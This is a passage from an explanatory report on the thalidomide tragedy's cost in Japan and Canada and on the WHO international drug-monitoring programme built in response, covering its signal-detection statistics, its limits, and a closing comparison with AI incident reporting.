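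The new rules require less paperwork, but the acceptance rate has fallen from 13 per cent to 8 per cent. By June 2026 the programme had accepted 18 of the 219 applications it had decided. Perhaps the applicants with the best evidence had already got in under the old rules. The committee may also be too strict. In July 2025 a federal judge set aside one refusal because the committee had blamed a genetic disorder without ordering a genetic test, as Singh (2025) reports in *Federal Court quashes thalidomide survivor support denial over lack of explanation*. More than 100 applications were still undecided in 2026, so the Canadian number may rise again.

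### What the delay cost

Thalidomide is dangerous to an embryo from day 34 to day 50 of pregnancy, counted from the start of the woman's last period. A full-term birth comes at about day 280, or 230 to 246 days after exposure. A woman who took the drug in that window just after the German withdrawal on 27 November 1961 was due in the second half of July 1962.

Kayamori counts 162 recognised victims born in Japan in 1962 and at least 50 born later. He told the Tokyo symposium that a prompt withdrawal might have saved those 50. That figure is too low because it leaves out the children born in the second half of 1962, whose mothers also took the drug after the German withdrawal. If the 1962 births were spread evenly through the year, about 75 of the 162 victims were born after mid-July. With the 50 born later, a prompt withdrawal might have saved about 125.

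Kayamori's chapter in Ohnishi and Hinoshita's handbook gives "more than 100", which is consistent with this estimate. The handbook's chart shows births by year, not month, so we have to assume they were spread evenly through the year. The result depends little on this assumption, since the total would drop below 100 only if fewer than 50 of the 162 children were born after mid-July.

Kawamata writes that the harm doubled while the drug stayed on sale. That would mean the delay harmed about 155 of the 309 victims, and that nearly two thirds of the 1962 births fell in the last five and a half months of the year. This is possible if sales were still growing fast in early 1962, but Dainippon had stopped advertising by then, so 125 seems the better guess.

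These figures cover only recognised victims. If the children who died early were born at about the same times as the recognised victims, about 400 of the estimated 1,000 affected births in Japan came after the German withdrawal.

The same calculation for Canada covers births from mid-July to early November 1962. If Webb's 115 cases were spread evenly over 1961 and 1962, about 17 were born in that period. But thalidomide did not reach Canadian pharmacies until April 1961, and children exposed from then on were born from mid-November. If all 115 were born between mid-November 1961 and early November 1962, about 36 were born in the period. The number among Webb's cases is probably between 17 and 36, perhaps towards the lower end if Merrell's letters in December persuaded some doctors. If Canada had 400 affected births, the range would be roughly 60 to 125.

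A prompt withdrawal would not have saved all of these children, because women already had tablets at home. In Japan, nearly all the affected children born in 1963 or later were exposed after the manufacturers stopped shipping on 17 May 1962, so their mothers took tablets that were already in shops or homes. A few recognised victims were born in 1964, so their mothers took thalidomide in the spring of 1963 at the earliest, more than seven months after the official withdrawal.

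Still, most of the 125 were probably avoidable. Isomin came in packs as small as twelve tablets, and someone who used it to sleep would have finished a pack bought in November 1961 within weeks. So much of what Japanese women took in the spring and summer of 1962 must have been bought after Dainippon knew about Lenz's warning. The company learned of it a week after the German withdrawal, and counting from that day lowers the total by only about three births.

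## What did the WHO build in response, and how well does it work?

In May 1962, while Japanese pharmacies were still selling thalidomide, the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked WHO to take an active part in making drugs safe. The resulting reporting system opened in February 1968, when the youngest recognised victims in Japan were three or four years old.

### Five years of preparation

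In 1963, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden put a draft resolution before the World Health Assembly (WHO, *Clinical and pharmacological evaluation of drugs*, 1963). The Assembly adopted resolution WHA16.36 at that meeting. WHO's *Networks* quotes its call for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", particularly after a medicine has gone on sale. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended effect of a medicine at a normal dose. The resolution also asked governments to tell WHO immediately when they banned or restricted a drug because of such reactions.

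A telegram could carry news of a ban, but reports of harm were harder to share because few countries had anyone to collect them. The United States started a voluntary reporting system in 1963 and Canada in 1965, according to *Faint Warning*. Ed Napke, who set up the Canadian system, had a computer but also filed the reports in pigeonholes, with coloured tabs on the severe or unusual ones. When tabs began to cluster, he knew that something might be wrong.

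WHO had no agreed method and no computer for monitoring drugs. According to *The Third Ten Years of the World Health Organization* (Litsios, 2008), the Assembly passed another resolution every year telling WHO to keep collecting information and discussing methods. In 1965 the United States offered to process the data. WHO accepted in 1966, and the Assembly approved a pilot project in 1967. The American government provided offices, equipment, computers and money for three years. President Lyndon Johnson wrote that the system would "help prevent widespread tragedy" of the kind thalidomide had caused.

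Some of this delay was unavoidable, since an international database would have been empty until national ones existed. The two years or more between the American offer and the opening are harder to excuse. Jan Venulet, the project's first head, thought it succeeded because of the careful preparation. His account is in *Drug Surveillance* (1994), the proceedings of an anniversary conference held by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

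### From Virginia to Geneva to Uppsala

The pilot opened on 7 February 1968 in Alexandria, Virginia. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each already had a national centre, which collects a country's reports and passes them on. Japan joined after the pilot, in the early 1970s, around the time its government was disputing in court that thalidomide had caused the injuries.

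Venulet's team had twelve posts and almost no ready-made software, and it received 24,719 case reports in two years. Identifying the drugs was one of its harder jobs because doctors usually reported the brand name. The team's pharmacist, Margaretha Helling-Borda, designed a reference list that linked each trade name to its active substance. By the end of 1991 the list had about 24,500 trade names for 6,300 substances. With such a list, a British report about Distaval and a Japanese one about Isomin would both have appeared under thalidomide.

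The Assembly approved the results in 1970 and asked WHO to make the system permanent. WHO moved the centre to its headquarters in Geneva, partly to keep it independent of any one member country. But in 1978 the daily operations moved to Uppsala, where the centre was part of the Swedish government's drug department and Sweden paid the running costs. In 1993 it had six staff for a database of more than a million reports. WHO still runs the programme, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre handles its operations.

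### How a report becomes a signal

A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient sends a report to the national centre. In most countries, specialists there assess how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. The centre then removes the patient's name and sends the report to VigiBase, the shared database in Uppsala, as the New Zealand medicines regulator Medsafe (2018) explains. Each report describes the patient, the reaction and the drugs the patient was taking, and includes any comments from the national centre. Some countries get most of their reports from drug companies instead of doctors.

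The Uppsala centre searches the database for signals and sends what it finds back to the national centres. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* quotes the WHO's definition of a signal as an "early concern or hypothesis about a possible medicines safety problem", which means it still has to be tested.

The first methods for finding signals were simple. Venulet's computer printed out every combination of drug and reaction not previously recorded, and the team sent the list to all the national centres. If a centre was interested in a combination, the computer flagged it whenever it came up again. The computer also produced separate lists of deaths, drug dependence and fetal disorders.

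Lists like these become unwieldy as a database grows. In the late 1990s, some thirty years after the pilot began, Uppsala started using a statistical measure called the information component, or IC:

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

"Observed" is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction. "Expected" is the number that would name both if the two were unrelated. In a hypothetical database of 1,000,000 reports, 500 name a certain drug and 200 name a certain birth defect. The defect appears in 0.02 per cent of all reports, so the expected number among the drug's 500 reports is 0.1. If 20 reports name both, the IC is log₂(20.5/0.6), or about 5.1.

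An IC of zero means the combination is no more common than expected, and each extra point means a doubling. The two halves in the formula keep very small counts from producing a high IC. A single report naming both the drug and the reaction would be ten times the expected 0.1, but its IC would be only about 1.3.

The IC compares reports with other reports because the database does not show how many people took the drug. It therefore depends partly on doctors' reporting habits. William Asscher, the head of a London medical school, told the 1993 conference that skin reactions made up a far larger share of reports in Australia than elsewhere, while heart problems were more prominent in American and British reports. A drug sold mainly in Australia could therefore get a high IC for rashes even if it caused no more of them than other drugs.

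Asscher concluded that countries could store their reports together but must not pool them. That seems too strict. An analyst can check whether a combination in the pooled reports is also unusual within each country. Without pooling, a reaction that harms one patient in 50,000 may never produce a pattern in a country as small as New Zealand. His warning is a good reason to have a specialist read the reports before anyone acts on a high score. The Uppsala centre was asking experts at the national centres to do this by 1993.

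### What countries did with the early signals

Venulet listed six problems that the centre had recognised by 1974:

| Drug and suspected harm | WHO signal | National follow-up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clindamycin (an antibiotic), inflammation of the colon | 30 March 1973 | 16 August 1974 | Letter to American doctors; British warning in 1976 |
| Erythromycin estolate (an antibiotic), jaundice | 30 March 1973 | 28 November 1973 | Warnings in Britain and Australia; withdrawal in Sweden |
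| Heparin (a blood thinner), fainting and dizziness | 30 September 1972 | 20 January 1973 | The manufacturer went back to its old preservative |
| Penicillamine (used for arthritis), kidney damage | 30 September 1972 | 1974 | Warning in a German medical journal |
| Tilidine (a painkiller), dependence | 31 December 1972 | 1974 | Finland refused to register it |
| Contraceptive pills, pregnancy caused by interaction with other drugs | 30 September 1972 | 1 June 1974 | Article in *The Lancet* |

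The centre recognised the clindamycin problem more than sixteen months before American doctors got their letter. That is longer than Japan took to withdraw thalidomide after West Germany did. The comparison is a little unfair, because regulators had good reason to keep clindamycin available for treating serious infections. But a letter could have told doctors to watch for bowel trouble while the drug stayed available.

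Venulet chose these examples himself, and he acknowledged that the centre sometimes only added evidence to a problem that others had noticed. The dates show that the centre was ahead of the national follow-up, but not that it was ahead of everyone. Countries could also respond differently to the same drug. Sweden withdrew erythromycin, while Britain and Australia only issued warnings.

In those years the centre did not publish its suspicions about particular drugs, because it regarded that as the job of the national centres. A doctor whose national centre kept quiet would have heard nothing from WHO. WHO now publishes signals in a newsletter, and since 2015 anyone has been able to look up summary data from VigiBase on a public website.

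Countries do not have to act on a signal. *Fluid Fakes, Contested Counterfeits* points out that WHO is not a regulator and cannot enforce its resolutions on member states. WHO also cannot order a company to withdraw a drug.

### Passing on news of bans

The 1963 request that governments report their own bans seems to have worked less well than the collection of case reports. In 1979 the United Nations General Assembly was still urging countries to exchange information about unsafe medicines. The UN asked governments in 1982 how they did this, and only 38 had replied by May 1983, according to its report *Exchange of information on banned hazardous chemicals and unsafe pharmaceutical products* (1983). Twenty of the 38 restricted the export of medicines they had banned or restricted at home, but only nine of those twenty had a law requiring someone to inform the importing country.

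The UN General Assembly had meanwhile asked for a single list of products that governments had banned, withdrawn or refused to approve. WHO's *Pharmaceuticals* (2001), which updates the list's section on medicines, covers decisions by 41 governments on 76 products. WHO warns that a country missing from an entry may have banned the drug without telling WHO.

The entry for amineptine, an antidepressant, shows that countries still acted unevenly even when they had the news. France suspended it in January 1999 because of the risk of abuse and dependence. Thailand followed that month, Brunei and Morocco in June, and Viet Nam in August. Oman put it under tighter control in April 2000, about fifteen months after France acted, which was again longer than Japan's delay over thalidomide. Amineptine was far less dangerous than thalidomide, so there was less need to hurry, but the list evidently did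 not make countries act together.

### Who reports, and who does not

The programme now has more than 170 full and associate members, whose countries have about 99 per cent of the world's population, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. VigiBase held 17 million reports in May 2018, and *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders' Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination* puts the total at more than 28 million by 2022. However, a member country can still send very few reports.

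Even rich countries miss most cases. According to *Faint Warning*, Health Canada conceded in the 2000s that it received reports of 1 to 10 per cent of suspected adverse reactions. Its spokesperson, Supriya Sharma, argued that the quality of the reports mattered more than their number.

She was partly right. Suppose the imaginary database above contained every case, and doctors had instead reported only a tenth of them. There would be 100,000 reports, with 50 for the drug, 20 for the defect and 2 for both. The IC would fall from 5.1 to about 2.3, so the combination would still stand out, but it would rest on two reports and be much easier to dismiss. Under-reporting also makes it impossible to tell how common a reaction is from the database.

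Missing reports are a worse problem if they come mostly from certain countries, because a medicine for a tropical disease may have nearly all its users in places with hardly any reporting. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on pharmacovigilance, the collection and study of reports of harm from medicines in use. It acknowledges that many developing countries contribute "a disproportionately small share of global safety data", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The resolution was the Assembly's first substantial update to the 1963 framework.

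The new resolution calls on countries to strengthen their monitoring and to use AI to find signals sooner. It is not binding, and national governments have to pay for the work. WHO and Uppsala had already trained health workers in Uganda and Eritrea in 2025 to use a phone app for reporting, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. An app makes it easier to send a report, but a busy doctor still has to suspect the drug and take the time to report it.

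### Would it have helped in 1961?

The system would have been most useful for detecting the nerve damage. Patients developed numbness while they were taking the drug, so their doctors could connect the two. If the German doctors who wrote to Grünenthal one by one had written to a national centre instead, officials would have had all the letters.

It is less certain that officials would have stopped sales. Thalidomide stayed on the British market for a year after doctors there began to hear about the nerve damage. Perhaps it is more realistic to think that West Germany would have required a prescription, which would have protected some of the women who bought the drug without one.

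The birth defects would have been harder to catch, because a doctor has to suspect a drug before reporting it. For most of 1961 the German paediatricians knew of dozens of malformed babies but had no drug to report. A register of birth defects would have helped them more, because it can show an increase before anybody knows the cause. Once Lenz and McBride each suspected thalidomide, a shared database could have brought their cases together. But in 1993 the Uppsala centre screened new reports only four times a year, and Lenz estimated that a three-month delay meant 150 to 300 more injured children.

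Canada would probably have gained from the personal contacts that the programme created. Venulet thought one of its most valuable effects, though unplanned, was that regulators in different countries got to know one another and could ask for advice. An official in Ottawa who doubted the "sketchy" reports could have telephoned a colleague in Australia and asked about McBride's patients.

Japan's ministry had heard of Lenz's warning by 6 December 1961, so a faster alert would have saved it a few days at most. Pooled cases from several countries would have been harder to dismiss as unscientific than one doctor's findings, but the ministry could still have dismissed them. In Sweden, an alert would have gone to the same officials who asked the newspapers to keep quiet. A database also could not have removed the tablets people already had at home.

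### A comparison with AI incidents

In November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines. WHO's drug programme also has no deadline for countries to act on an alert, and the clindamycin case shows how long a country can take.

The drug programme had a common reporting form, an agreed list of reactions and a dictionary of brand names. AI companies and governments would need something similar. Several products with different names may run on the same AI model, and a government that reads about a failure in one may not realise that its own hospitals use another.

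There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. Thalidomide was the same substance in Hamburg in 1958 and in Sapporo in 1962, but developers often change their AI models, so a report about last year's version may no longer apply. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use, so a report would have to describe these.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can often keep records of what their products did, so they don't have to rely on a doctor to suspect a problem. But this leaves much of the evidence with the company, as happened when the letters about nerve damage went to Grünenthal. If an alert system depends on developers to report their own incidents, outsiders would need some way to check those records.
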